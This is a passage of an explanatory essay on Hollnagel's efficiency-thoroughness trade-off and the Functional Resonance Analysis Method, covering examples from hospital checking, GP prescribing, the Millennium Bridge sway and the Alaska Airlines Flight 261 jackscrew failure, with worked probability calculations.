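- "It must be ready in time"
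- "If you don't say anything, I won't either"

Organisations have their own rules. Hollnagel's slides mention cutting redundancy and unnecessary cost, meeting production targets, and "negative reporting", in which staff report only when something is wrong and managers take silence to mean all is well.

Managers make the same kinds of trade-offs as operators, and Hollnagel thought managers may rely on these trade-offs more. Operators usually have tools and training for a job with a clear beginning and end. Managers work further from the events, with scattered information, so the system is less tractable for them. Yet schemes for classifying human error deal almost entirely with operators.

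### How one person's saving depends on another's

Two of the rules, about earlier and later checks, make sense only if other people are being thorough. Hounsgaard found a chain of such assumptions in Danish health care. A general practitioner sent patients for CT scans when he suspected cancer. He was supposed to read the full report but read only the headings, which saved time for other patients. He expected the headings to include everything that needed action. But hospital staff followed their procedure and put only the main finding about cancer in the heading. Other findings, which might also need treatment, appeared further down.

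Some patients then went to a spine centre, where doctors were supposed to look at the scan before admission but normally looked only at the referral letter and the patient's age. They had a target of assessing every referral on the day it came in, and they pointed out that both the hospital and the GP had already checked the scan. So three groups could each handle a patient in a way that usually worked, and all three could still miss an unexpected finding. The spine doctors' shortcut came partly from the centre's target, and the hospital staff were not taking a shortcut.

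Hounsgaard described the chain in a talk, but did not report how often a finding went astray or whether a patient came to harm. She did report that the spine centre had two official categories for referrals, "urgent" and "normal". The six doctors who sorted referrals had privately added others, such as "urgent +" and "urgent ++", and each believed that the other five were following the procedure.

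One organisation's thoroughness can also push another towards efficiency. Every airline has its own handling procedure, and a ground crew that serves many airlines often works from a general version. Hollnagel described an accident that happened while a ground crew was pushing an aircraft back from its gate. The pilots were still waiting for an instruction to release the parking brake when the driver of the pushback vehicle received a thumbs-up and started. The driver felt resistance and applied more power, and the nose landing gear collapsed. Each airline may have had good reasons for its procedure, but together they gave the ground crew more procedures than it could easily keep separate.

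Reliance on others can undo the benefit of a second check. The following calculation illustrates this, though it is not Hollnagel's and its numbers are invented. A checker who catches 90% of faults misses 10%. If a second checker works independently to the same standard, both miss only 10% × 10% of faults, or 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 60%, both miss 40% × 40%, or 16%, which is more than one careful checker would miss alone.

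Each checker's decision to relax can look sensible. If the first still catches 90% of faults and only the second drops to 60%, together they miss 4%, far fewer than the 10% one checker would miss alone. But if both reason this way, like the six spine doctors who each thought they were the only exception, the pair can miss more than a single careful checker would. To do at least as well as that checker, each must catch about 68% of faults.

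The calculation assumes that the checkers work independently, but in hospitals they rarely do. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse. Those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

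An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a fall of about 29%. If a second nurse had caught 90% of the errors the first missed, the rate would have dropped to about 0.3. The actual second check fell far short of that, but not necessarily because nurses relaxed when a colleague was there. Some errors may be hard for any checker to see, and a nurse who has just heard the wrong dose read aloud may miss it even when trying hard.

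Telling everyone to be thorough all the time would not solve this. Hollnagel pointed to work-to-rule protests, in which employees follow every instruction exactly and output collapses, with no guarantee that safety improves. He suggested insisting on thoroughness where work passes between parts of a system, if people know that the handover is critical. In the Danish case, that could mean requiring the hospital to list in the heading every finding that needs action, so that the GP could keep reading only the headings.

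### A field study of prescribing

Grant and Guthrie (2017), in *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines*, looked for the trade-off in how eight general practices in Scotland and England handled prescription requests from patients who had not come in to see a doctor. A researcher watched staff for 1,787 hours between 2011 and 2014, and the study also drew on 62 interviews. Receptionists processed requests for drugs that a doctor had already approved for repeated use. Requests for other drugs, which the practices called "acute", needed more thought.

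Practices 2 and 7 were both in poor urban areas of Scotland. Each had about 9,000 patients and 2,000 requests a week, and they had similar numbers of doctors and receptionists. In Practice 7, an experienced secretary could issue, change and print prescriptions for a wide range of drugs with little oversight. The researcher saw her cut a painkiller prescription from 300 tablets to 224 so that the patient's drugs would run out together. In Practice 2, receptionists could issue only approved repeat prescriptions, and a doctor had to review everything else.

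Each approach had risks. Practice 7 depended heavily on what one secretary knew. In Practice 2, patients could wait longer for treatment, and doctors had less time for other work. Hollnagel linked safety with thoroughness, but Grant and Guthrie argued that speed also makes patients safer, because a late prescription can harm them too. They still thought the faster approaches were riskier overall, because these relied more on administrative staff.

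The study shows that people in such practices face this choice and make it differently at different stages of the same routine. It does not show which choice is safer, because Grant and Guthrie did not compare how many prescribing errors or injuries followed from each approach. They recommended that future researchers combine observations like theirs with data on outcomes.

### Can the principle be wrong?

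A sceptic could object that the principle fits any outcome in hindsight. In his slides, Hollnagel wrote that people practically always make such trade-offs, and that making one is never wrong in itself. An investigator who looks for one after an accident is therefore almost certain to find it.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of the book, describes a case from it in which a farmer began chemotherapy for stomach cancer before anyone had read the final pathology report, which showed that he had lymphoma instead. He wanted to be ready for the hay season, and the oncologist was about to leave for a two-week conference. The farmer died after five months of the wrong treatment. Favoring efficiency over thoroughness explains this error well. But if the oncologist had waited for the report and the cancer had spread in the meantime, an investigator could have used the same principle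 to blame too much thoroughness.

Investigators can also disagree about whether an action favors efficiency or thoroughness. *Efficiency over thoroughness in laboratory testing decision making in primary care* links test ordering with efficiency, because busy clinicians often think of tests as trivial and order them out of habit, although a doctor who orders an extra blood test might seem thorough.

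Hollnagel knew about the danger of hindsight. In the book's first chapter, *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, he described finding a cause as a social or psychological process that takes place after the event. He also noted in his slides that when efficiency turns out badly, people are expected to have been thorough. But he used the trade-off principle to support a much larger claim, that accidents need not begin with a failure. In a passage that mamund copied, he made that claim conditional on the principle being correct, so it matters whether anyone could find out that the principle was wrong.

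The best reply is that the principle becomes testable when an analyst adds facts about a particular workplace. The analyst can then predict, before anything goes wrong, which check staff will drop when their workload increases, and observers can see whether they drop it. The idea of a household budget works the same way. Finding a family that spends little on food doesn't refute it, but someone who knows enough about that family can predict what it will give up if the rent rises.

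One fairly definite prediction in the book, which Grant and Guthrie quoted, is that when demands for output are high, people cut thoroughness until they meet their targets. Practice 7 fits this prediction, but Practice 2 does not, at least in how it dealt with acute requests. A defender could say that the doctors in Practice 2 must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps in their consultations. That may be true, but the study did not measure it. The defence is also useful only if the defender says in advance where time will be saved, because anyone who searches a busy practice long enough will find a shortcut.

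Patient Safety Solutions called the principle "a great concept looking for a useful application" and expected it to be most useful in designing new processes. Hounsgaard has used it that way, and reported that over six years the 17 rules had helped her predict how people's work would vary in a workflow she was designing. She did not say how many of her predictions were wrong.

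## How can normal performance combine into an accident?

The efficiency–thoroughness trade-off explains why someone takes a shortcut that usually works. To explain accidents, Hollnagel also had to show how several such shortcuts, none of them serious, could together do real harm. His answer was the four principles behind the Functional Resonance Analysis Method: success and failure have the same origins, people can only roughly fit their work to the conditions they meet (approximate adjustment), outcomes can be emergent, and variability can resonate.

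### The same origins for success and failure

After an accident, safety managers usually look for the cause and try to remove it. In his short user guide, *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) called this "find-and-fix". He pointed out that it makes sense only if things that go wrong have different causes from things that go right. Otherwise, removing the causes of accidents would also remove the causes of good results.

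Hollnagel thinks good and bad results have much the same causes, since both come from everyday adjustments. He quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources".

Leveson could not see which "things" were supposed to happen in the same way whether the outcome is good or bad, since the outcome of an action also depends on what happened before it. When the nurse checks an infusion after fourteen minutes instead of ten, the delay usually does no harm. If a patient reacts badly to the drug in the eleventh minute, the nurse has done nothing unusual, but any explanation of the injury has to include the reaction. The principle is therefore plausible for the nurse's decision, but not for everything that led to the injury.

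Hollnagel's wording has also changed. Hollnagel (2013), in *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, attributed success to an ability to anticipate risks and failure to the temporary or permanent absence of that ability. This gives success and failure different origins. The 2018 guide avoids this problem by tracing both to adjustments that are never exact.

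Leveson also argued that people learn little from success. Suppose, she wrote, that her husband always fills the car's tank before coming home, so she never checks the fuel gauge. One day he doesn't fill it, and she runs out of fuel far from a petrol station. She had learned from the good days only that she didn't need to check. This is a strong argument against trusting one's own good record, but a weaker one against studying normal work, because an observer who asked the couple about their habits could have noticed the problem before she ran out of fuel.

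### Outcomes that no single part explains

According to Hollnagel, the variation in a single function is rarely large enough to cause an accident by itself, or even to count as a malfunction. But variations in several functions can combine unexpectedly and have an effect out of proportion to any one of them.

In the 2013 report, Hollnagel distinguished between resultant and emergent outcomes. An outcome is resultant if the properties of a system's components explain it, as when a lamp goes out because its filament has snapped. It is emergent if nobody could predict it from knowledge of the components or break it down into their separate contributions. A traffic jam can be emergent, because it can form on a busy road even when every car works and every driver drives normally.

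Perrow and Hollnagel both thought that accidents can come from combinations that take people by surprise, and that tight coupling helps the trouble spread. Perrow's system accidents combine failures, so an operator who understood everything could point to the parts that had failed. In Hollnagel's theory, normal variations in performance can combine into an accident even if no part has failed.

In his 2008 slides, Hollnagel quoted an analysis of an airprox, an incident in which two aircraft come too close to each other. These two came within 1.6 nautical miles horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The trouble began with uncertainty about a plan that controllers had made while handing over a sector of airspace. Controllers in the two sectors had conflicting goals and little time, and the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system added surprises. The analysts found no root cause. They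 concluded that working methods developed over many years had been inadequate for this combination of circumstances.

The case shows why an investigator might stop looking for a single cause. It is less convincing as an example of an accident without failures, because the analysts also listed "coordination breakdowns" among the contributing factors, and Perrow could reasonably have counted those as failures.

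Hollnagel sometimes goes further and calls emergent outcomes "non-causal". He is arguing against what he calls the causality credo, the belief that bad outcomes have bad causes, that investigators can find those causes given enough time and information, and that all accidents are therefore preventable. He has good reasons to doubt each part of the credo, but those reasons don't show that an accident had no causes. In a traffic jam, for example, a driver brakes because the car ahead has braked.

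He also compares how trouble spreads to the small-world phenomenon, in which a short chain of acquaintances connects two strangers. Yet each link in such a chain is a particular person who knows another, so someone can trace a chain afterwards even if nobody can list all the chains in advance.

### Physical, stochastic and functional resonance

The word "resonance" comes from physics. A child's swing has a natural frequency, the rate at which it moves back and forth after one push. Someone who gives it small pushes at that rate can make it swing very high, because each push adds to the existing movement. At other rates, many of the pushes work against the movement. Large structures behave the same way, so a small force can damage one if it repeats at the right frequency.

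Stochastic resonance is an effect in which random noise helps a device detect a weak signal. Suppose a detector responds only to values above 10, and a signal rises and falls between 0 and 8. The detector never responds to the signal alone. Adding noise between −3 and 3 can push the total past 10, but only when the signal is near its peak, so the detector's responses reveal the signal's rhythm.

Hollnagel (2006) wrote in a set of slides that he had derived functional resonance from the theory of stochastic resonance, in which noise can make a weak signal detectable. In his version, the signal is the normal variability of one function, such as how late a nurse hands over a patient, and the noise is the variability of all the functions around it. Each is too small to notice, but together they can push the function beyond its normal limits.

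Hollnagel called this effect functional resonance because the variation in the other functions is not random noise. People behave and respond to one another in fairly regular ways, so their variations may coincide for reasons an analyst can find. He added that variations can also dampen each other, as when a quick laboratory makes up for a late blood sample.

### The Millennium Bridge

Hollnagel's 2008 slides also include the London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames. It opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed severely, even though nothing had broken and people were simply walking across it.

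Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the engineering firm that helped design the bridge, explained the sway in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. Up to 2,000 people were on the bridge at once. By chance, enough of them stepped in time to move it slightly sideways. People find it more comfortable to walk in time with a moving surface, so more of them fell into step. Their sideways pushes then matched the bridge's own frequency and made it sway more.

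This account fits Hollnagel's theory well, because each walker made a small, sensible adjustment and the adjustments reinforced one another. But the engineers' tests also showed that the faster the bridge moved sideways, the harder people pushed it in the direction it was already going, and this effect did not depend on a particular frequency. The tests gave the relation F = K × V, where F is the average sideways force from one walker, V is the sideways velocity of the bridge and K is a constant.

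A bridge normally has some damping, which makes a sway die away. Each walker cancelled a little of that damping. Enough remained to keep the bridge nearly still until the number of walkers passed a critical point, when the sway grew until people had trouble walking. This explains why the movement started when the bridge was crowded and died down when people left or stood still.

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argued that walking in step was a consequence of the bridge's sway rather than its cause. In their example, two people put a foot down at the same moment, one leaning left and the other right, and their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck then slides left, one person's leg becomes more slanted and pushes harder sideways, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. The difference drives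 the deck further left. A crowd can therefore increase the sway even if its members step at different times.

Belykh and colleagues wrote the critical number of walkers as N = −c₀/σ, where c₀ is the bridge's own damping and σ is the average damping each walker adds. Since σ is usually negative, adding people usually reduces the total damping. If each walker cancelled 0.5% of the bridge's damping, for example, 200 walkers would cancel all of it.

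They tested the idea with three computer models, adding walkers one at a time. In one model the walkers could not change the timing of their steps, and the bridge still became unstable. In the other two, the walkers fell into step only after the sway had begun to grow. The critical number of walkers was smallest when the bridge's frequency was 10% to 30% higher than the walkers' stride frequency, not when the two matched.

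The models greatly simplify walking, but observations of real bridges also suggest that a crowd can make a bridge sway without walking in step. Belykh and colleagues found reports of similar swaying on about 30 bridges, with little evidence that people had synchronized their steps. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed at two frequencies at once under a crowd returning from a balloon festival, and neither frequency matched the average walking pace.

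The bridge is still a good example of normal performance combining into a dangerous effect, and a better one if Belykh and colleagues are right that the walkers didn't have to coordinate. But it is a poor example of resonance in the ordinary sense of matching frequencies.

The bridge also shows that an emergent outcome can become predictable. Watching people walk on firm ground and measuring an empty bridge would not have revealed how people push on a moving deck. Once Arup's engineers had measured this, they could calculate how many walkers would start the sway and how much damping would prevent it. They planned to install 37 fluid-filled dampers. Hollnagel equates emergent outcomes with intractable systems, but the engineers could calculate this one after a few months of research.

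### Six small delays

Hollnagel's principles do not include a formula for how normal variations combine. An invented example can provide one and show how much of his theory follows from ordinary statistics.

Suppose giving a patient an urgent drug takes six steps in sequence, each carried out by a different person. On average each step takes as long as planned, but its timing varies with a standard deviation of one minute. The patient comes to harm if the total delay exceeds six minutes, an average of more than one minute per step. A one-minute delay is ordinary for a single step, which runs at least that late in about one of every six treatments if the times follow a bell curve.

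The chance of harm depends on whether the steps tend to run late together. If every pair of steps has the same correlation, ρ, the variance of the total delay is:

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of steps and σ is the standard deviation of each. With six steps and a standard deviation of one minute, the results are:

| Correlation between each pair | Variance of total delay | Standard deviation of total delay | Chance of harm |
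|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3 | 1.7 minutes | 0.03% |
| 0 | 6 | 2.4 minutes | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.0 minutes | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 4.6 minutes | 9.5% |

When the steps vary independently, those that finish early usually make up for those that finish late. A correlation of 0.5 between steps makes harm about 13 times as likely, even though no step is slower on average or more variable. A staff shortage could produce such a correlation by delaying everyone on the same day. Hollnagel allowed for this in his 2013 report, where functions can affect one another directly or through shared conditions. A negative correlation, as when people hurry because a colleague was late, makes harm much rarer.

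Even independent variations can matter if people repeat an activity often enough. If the variations were independent, a hospital that gave the drug 1,000 times a year would still expect about seven patients to come to harm. In his slides, Hollnagel quoted a similar explanation of road accidents by the traffic researcher Heikki Summala. Millions of drivers habitually leave slightly too little room, and occasionally one of them meets something unusual.

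The example supports Hollnagel's claim that an accident does not have to begin with a failure. If a step counts as failed only when it runs more than three minutes late, then with a correlation of 0.5, over 90% of the harmful treatments would include no failed step. An investigator looking for the step that went wrong would usually find six people who had each been a little slow.

But this result depends on the definition of failure. If a step counts as a failure when it runs more than two minutes late, about two-thirds of the same harmful treatments include at least one failure. Hollnagel acknowledged in a footnote to the 2013 report that how much variability is acceptable depends on the activity and the conditions. So the investigator's threshold for failure may determine whether an accident counts as a combination of failures, as in Perrow's theory, or of only normal variations.

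The example gives less support to Hollnagel's claim that the older methods can't handle such outcomes. The formula is standard statistics. A risk analyst who assumed the steps were independent would badly underestimate the danger, but could correct this by estimating the correlation. The effect isn't really out of proportion to its causes either. Six delays of a minute add up to six minutes, and the harm seems disproportionate only because the patient can't wait any longer.

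Hollnagel is right that studying the steps one by one is not enough. Each step has the same standard deviation in every row of the table, but the chance of harm ranges from 0.03% to 9.5%. The analyst also has to know how the steps vary together.

### Is resonance only a metaphor?

A critic could say that the word "resonance" makes a vague idea sound like physics. In physics, engineers can use resonance to calculate how far a structure will move. If a structure has 1% of the damping that would just stop it from oscillating, a rhythmic push at its natural frequency will move it about 50 times as far as a steady push of the same strength. Hollnagel's principles include no such calculation. None of the calculations above needed a frequency, and nobody has defined the natural frequency of a hospital ward.

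In the 2018 guide, Hollnagel wrote that functions affect one another "in analogy with" physical resonance. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a summary on the method's website, says the analogy emphasises "a dynamic phenomenon" that a simple combination of causal links cannot explain.

That is a fair reply to the charge of bad physics. But the word is useful only if "dynamic" means more than correlation. In the drug example it doesn't, because a staff shortage delays all six steps and none of the steps makes the shortage worse. "Common cause" would be a clearer name for that. The bridge was different because people reacted to the sway and their reactions increased it.

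Workplaces can have feedback loops. Suppose the staff of a ward are an hour behind, so they hurry and make mistakes. Correcting the mistakes adds g hours of work for every hour they are behind, so the original hour eventually grows to 1/(1 − g) hours. If g is 0.5, they end up two hours behind, and if it is 0.9, ten hours. If g reaches 1, they never catch up. A small change in how people react can therefore make a very large difference to the delay. "Feedback" describes this more exactly than "resonance", but it is a dynamic effect in Hollnagel's sense.

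The distinction matters when estimating risk from past records. If a shared pressure makes the steps run late together, an analyst can estimate the correlation from old timings and calculate the risk. With feedback, old timings may mislead, because the ward can cope well until it gets busy enough for g to approach 1. According to Ingenia's article, a bridge's good record with small crowds is likewise no guide to what will happen once the crowd reaches the critical number.

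To use either idea before an accident, an analyst has to know how people's work normally varies. Hollnagel thought that one description of the daily activity and its expected variability could replace many separate accident reports. Leveson doubted that anyone could write such a description, because there are too many ways to do most jobs. In many accidents she had investigated, the operators' actions puzzled everyone at first. She wrote that the actions usually made sense afterwards but would have been very hard to predict.

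## How is a functional resonance analysis carried out?

FRAM is Hollnagel's procedure for writing the kind of description that Leveson thought impossible. It stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model when he introduced it in 2004, but by his 2008 slides he had renamed it the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. The new name suits it better, because analysts can also use FRAM on work that has never led to an accident and on untried procedures. Hollnagel used the instructions on a cup of instant noodles to teach the method in his 2018 guide.

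### A method without a model

The change from "model" to "method" also reflects Hollnagel's argument that most other methods come with a model of the system already built in. Someone who draws a fault tree has decided, before looking at the system, that failures at the bottom combine into an accident at the top. Hollnagel calls FRAM a "method-sine-model" ("sine" is Latin for "without"). Analysts build the model during the analysis by listing functions, in any order, and connecting two of them only when they find that one depends on the other.

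A FRAM model therefore has no fixed levels or sequence. An analyst describes an airline's decision about maintenance schedules in the same format as a mechanic's hour of greasing parts, and does not have to treat one as the deeper cause of the other.

FRAM makes no assumptions about how a particular hospital or airline fits together, but it does make some about what kinds of things an analyst will find there. Its users must describe work as functions with up to six features, though Hollnagel concedes that other features, or a completely different set, might work as well. They also begin with assumptions about how much people, organisations and machines vary, and accept his principles about how normal variations combine.

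### Flight 261 and its jackscrew

Alaska Airlines Flight 261 was one of the first accidents to which researchers applied FRAM. Investigators could explain the crash by a broken part or by years of decisions. In *The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident*, Woltjer and Hollnagel (2007) applied each step of the method, which they still called an accident model, to the crash. Most of the facts needed for such an analysis are in the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

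The aircraft was an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco and Seattle. Its horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the top of the tail, tilts to keep the aircraft's nose at the right angle. A motor moves the stabilizer by turning a long screw, the jackscrew, through a fixed nut. The nut is softer than the screw and wears down over the years, so mechanics have to grease it and check how worn it is.

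On 31 January 2000, the stabilizer stopped responding as the aircraft climbed. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, the pilots flew by hand for about two hours, then ran the motor again while looking for the fault. The jammed screw came free and the aircraft dived. The pilots recovered, but the screw soon separated from the nut completely and the aircraft fell into the Pacific. About 90% of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away before the rest sheared off.

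### Step 1: describe the functions

A function is something people, an organisation or a machine must do to get a result, such as filling a glass, treating emergency patients or washing clothes. Analysts name it with a verb, as in "to lubricate the jackscrew". The name gives the purpose but not the means, since people can do the same job in different ways. Hollnagel advises starting with four to six main functions and covering the whole activity before describing any of them in detail. Otherwise a team studying an accident can easily become too absorbed in one part of it.

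A diagram in Hollnagel's 2008 slides has ten functions that match this accident. Six concern the design and upkeep of the aircraft: aircraft design, certification, maintenance oversight, lubrication, end-play checking and jackscrew replacement. (End play is how far the screw can move within the nut, which shows how worn the threads are.) The other four concern the tail in flight: moving the jackscrew, moving the stabilizer, limiting the stabilizer's movement and controlling the aircraft's pitch.

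Analysts then describe each function by up to six aspects. The right-hand column of this table applies these aspects to lubrication. Its entries are illustrative and based on the accident report, not taken from Woltjer and Hollnagel.

| Aspect | Meaning | "To lubricate the jackscrew" |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | What the function uses or transforms, or the signal that starts it | A task card that has come due |
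| **Output** | The result | A greased screw and nut |
| **Precondition** | What must be true before the function starts | Open access panels, a clear grease passage |
| **Resource** | What the function uses up or needs while it runs | Grease, a mechanic, a lift truck, a lamp |
| **Control** | What guides or regulates it | The instructions on the card |
| **Time** | Deadlines, durations and the order of tasks | At most eight months since the last greasing |

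Some entries could go in more than one row. For example, an analyst might treat the open panels as the signal to start, and Hollnagel says the choice matters little as long as they appear somewhere. Not every function needs all six aspects. The main functions need at least an input and an output, but recording only those two produces just a flow chart.

Analysts link two functions by giving the output of one the same name as an aspect of the other. A free program called the FRAM Model Visualiser then draws the line between them. If maintenance oversight produces "interval approvals", for example, an analyst can make these the Time aspect of both lubrication and end-play checking, so that one decision affects both jobs.

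The program also puts a red ring around any aspect that lacks a source or a destination. This can reveal steps that people take for granted. In the noodle example, waiting for the noodles to soften has a time aspect of two to three minutes, but nothing in the first draft supplied that number, so Hollnagel had to add another function, reading the instructions.

His claim that the method itself ensures a complete model wherever the analyst starts is true only in a narrow sense, because the program checks only the items that someone has named. After the crash, investigators found dry residue plugging the passage that carried grease into the nut. If an analyst had left "a clear grease passage" out of the table above, no red ring would have appeared.

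### Deciding where to stop

Each new aspect needs a source, and each source can have aspects of its own, so a model could grow forever. Analysts prevent this by dividing functions into foreground and background. A foreground function is one whose variations might affect the result. A background function supplies something that the analyst treats as constant during the activity, such as a written instruction or a mechanic's training. The instruction may still be wrong, since the analyst assumes only that it won't change while someone is following it.

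The choice depends on the period under study. For an analyst of one evening's greasing, the approved interval is a fixed number on a card, and approving it is a background function. For someone studying fifteen years of maintenance, the approvals belong in the foreground, because the airline kept changing the interval. Here is how often Alaska Airlines required its mechanics to grease the jackscrew, according to the NTSB:

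| Date | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 |
| March 1987 | 500 |
| July 1988 | 1,000 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 |
| December 1994 | 1,600 |
| July 1996 | About 2,550 (eight months) |

The software makes it easy to mistake a gap in the analyst's knowledge for stability, because it automatically classes a function as background if the analyst has described only its outputs. If the analyst knows that the airline issued intervals but not how it chose them, the approvals will turn grey on the screen, the color for functions that don't vary. Hollnagel tells analysts to ask whether the output of any background function could vary and, if so, to expand that function, but they have to remember to ask.

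### Step 2: describe how the outputs vary

Hollnagel is mainly interested in variation that shows up in a function's output. If two mechanics hold the grease gun differently but leave the nut equally well greased, the difference doesn't matter.

He gives three reasons why an output may vary. The first is variation in whoever or whatever performs the function, as when a mechanic is tired. The second is variation in the surroundings. The third, which he considers the most important, is variation in the functions that came before. All three could have affected the last greasing of the accident aircraft, in San Francisco in September 1999. The mechanic responsible told investigators that crews there usually did the job outdoors in the evening, even in the rain, standing in the basket of a lift truck. He wore a head lamp in the dark. Because of the approved interval, the jackscrew had gone months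 without grease before he reached it.

Until analysts know better, Hollnagel suggests that they make these assumptions:

| Type of function | How often it varies | How much it varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Technological** | Rarely | Little |
| **Human** | Often, and sometimes abruptly | A lot |
| **Organisational** | Slowly | A lot |

He offers them as starting points, not as measurements. Two of them fit Flight 261 well. The San Francisco mechanic thought the greasing took about an hour, including opening the panels, while a mechanic who had done it in Oakland in 1997 said "a couple of hours". Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, put it at 4.5 person-hours, but it gave that figure two years after the crash, when it had good reason to describe the job as long. The airline changed its greasing interval only five times between 1985 and 1996, but the last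 interval was about five times as long as the shortest.

The assumption about technology fits this case badly. In the 1960s, engineers at the manufacturer, then called Douglas, expected the gap between screw and nut to grow by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. In 1967 they reported that six jackscrews on the DC-9, an earlier aircraft in the same family, were wearing five to seven times as fast. They hardened the screw, but another airline reported a similarly fast case in 1990. Hollnagel allows for parts that wear out and tells analysts to drop the default when they have reason to. Here, they would have had to read the manufacturer's letters to find that reason.

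Next, analysts describe each output's timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). Precision is relative to the next function. An output is precise if that function can use it as it is, and acceptable if the function can use it with some adjustment. A team that needs more detail can also record whether an action was too long, too weak, in the wrong direction or aimed at the wrong object.

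In the end-play check, for example, a mechanic pulls on the stabilizer with a restraining fixture and reads from a dial how far the screw moves in the nut. The screw in a new assembly moves between 0.003 and 0.010 inch. If it moves more than 0.040 inch, the airline must replace the assembly. After the crash, the NTSB tested fixtures that Alaska Airlines had made for itself and found that none matched Boeing's drawing. Some read low by up to about 0.005 inch. With such a fixture, a mechanic could measure a gap of 0.042 inch as 0.037 and pass a jackscrew that needed replacing. The investigators could not test the fixture used on the accident aircraft because it no longer worked, and the airline maintained that Douglas had made it. They also concluded from a statistical study that, in general, checks made with the jackscrew still on the aircraft were very unreliable.

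An analyst would therefore probably mark the check as on time but imprecise. Lubrication is harder to classify. The September 1999 greasing was on time by the airline's eight-month schedule, and the manufacturer's newest documents allowed up to 3,600 flight hours between greasings. But it was very late by the manufacturer's older recommendation of 600 to 900 hours. Hollnagel's standard is whether the greasing met the needs of the next function, and the nut needed grease sooner than any of the newer schedules provided it.

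Accident reports are a poor source for how people normally do the job. The two mechanics were describing their habits to investigators after a fatal crash. When an investigator asked the one from San Francisco how he judged whether the greasing was going properly and when to stop, he answered, "I don't." This lack of a check may have been common among mechanics or peculiar to him, and an analyst would need to watch many ordinary greasings to find out.

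### Models and instantiations

A FRAM model contains every coupling that could matter, which Hollnagel calls potential couplings. Only some of them are active in a particular scenario, and he calls the model with just those couplings an instantiation. An instantiation might represent a past accident, tomorrow's shift or an imagined emergency.

His slides illustrate the difference with an aircraft preparing for take-off. The model includes the taxi briefing, air traffic control clearance, two checklists and taxiing, with lines for all the ways these could affect one another. One crew might finish a checklist before the aircraft moves, and another might do it on the way to the runway. Each case is a separate instantiation of the same model. An analyst needs an instantiation to say which functions are upstream, meaning they are performed earlier and can affect the rest, and which are downstream.

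A model of Flight 261 needs a coupling from end-play checking to jackscrew replacement, because a bad reading should lead to a new part. In the instantiation for this aircraft, that coupling was never active. The aircraft had its last end-play check in Oakland in September 1997, after 17,699 flight hours, according to Code7700, an aviation website. Someone had recommended replacing the worn jackscrew and was overruled, according to a summary of the accident by EBSCO, a reference publisher. A FRAM analyst would want to know why. The staff may have measured again and trusted a lower reading, which would be the ordinary variability of an unreliable test, or a manager may have ignored a reading over the limit, which most people would call a failure.

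Hollnagel says analysts should look for resonance only in an instantiation of the model, since the model itself has too many possible combinations to trace. He also advises them to describe the potential variability first, so that they don't limit themselves to what happened on one day. When they study an accident, they should model the activity as it happens when it goes well, then look for what was different when the accident happened.

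Following this advice, an analyst would compare the accident aircraft with the rest of the fleet, which had the same mechanics, tools and schedules. In August 2000, Alaska Airlines grounded 18 of its 34 MD-80s, the family that includes the MD-83, because mechanics might have checked them with a homemade fixture. When the airline measured them again with Boeing's tool, all 18 were within limits. This suggests that the accident aircraft had some problem of its own, but by then the FAA had already ordered extra inspections and the airline was greasing its jackscrews every 650 hours, which weakens the evidence.

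### Step 3: trace how the variations affect one another

Analysts next follow each output downstream and ask whether the functions that receive it will dampen or amplify its variability. An imprecise output tends to increase variability downstream, because someone has to take time from other work to check or interpret it. A precise output can reduce that variability. Analysts trace these effects by hand, and Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings. In one of his hospital examples, checking a patient's identity depends on five earlier couplings and feeds three later ones.

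People often dampen variability without being told to. The Oakland mechanic brushed grease onto the screw as instructed, then added more by hand because he did not think the brush was enough. "More's better," he told investigators. The extra grease may give some protection if the next greasing is late or careless.

The longer intervals amplified variability. When the airline greased jackscrews every 500 hours, a mechanic who missed one greasing left a jackscrew without grease for 1,000 hours. Once someone else had decided to extend the interval to 2,550 hours, the same lapse was more serious, because it would leave the jackscrew without grease for 5,100 hours.

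The two intervals also depended on each other. In April 1996, Alaska Airlines extended the time between its C checks, which are major inspections, to 15 months. Mechanics checked end play at every second C check, so they now did it every 30 months, or about every 9,550 flight hours. Three months later the airline extended the greasing interval too. At the wear rate Douglas had expected, the gap between screw and nut would grow by about 0.010 inch in 9,550 hours, well within the limit. At the rate of the fast-wearing nut reported in 1990, it would grow by 0.054 inch, more than the entire 0.040 inch allowed. The long interval between checks was therefore reasonable only if the greasing was good, and the longer greasing interval made that less certain.

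The people who approved these changes had not compared the two jobs in this way. To justify its greasing interval, the airline cited a longer one that an industry review board had recommended. According to the board's chairman, who worked for the FAA, its members had extended the interval for a package of tasks without analysing each one. Nobody had consulted Boeing's design engineers.

How much difference did the longer interval between end-play checks make? The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate. Mechanics finished the last check around 1 October 1997, and the airline's MD-80s flew about 318 hours a month on average. If the accident aircraft did the same, its next check would have been due at these times:

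| Schedule | Next check due |
|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines, 1985: 5,000 hours | January 1999 |
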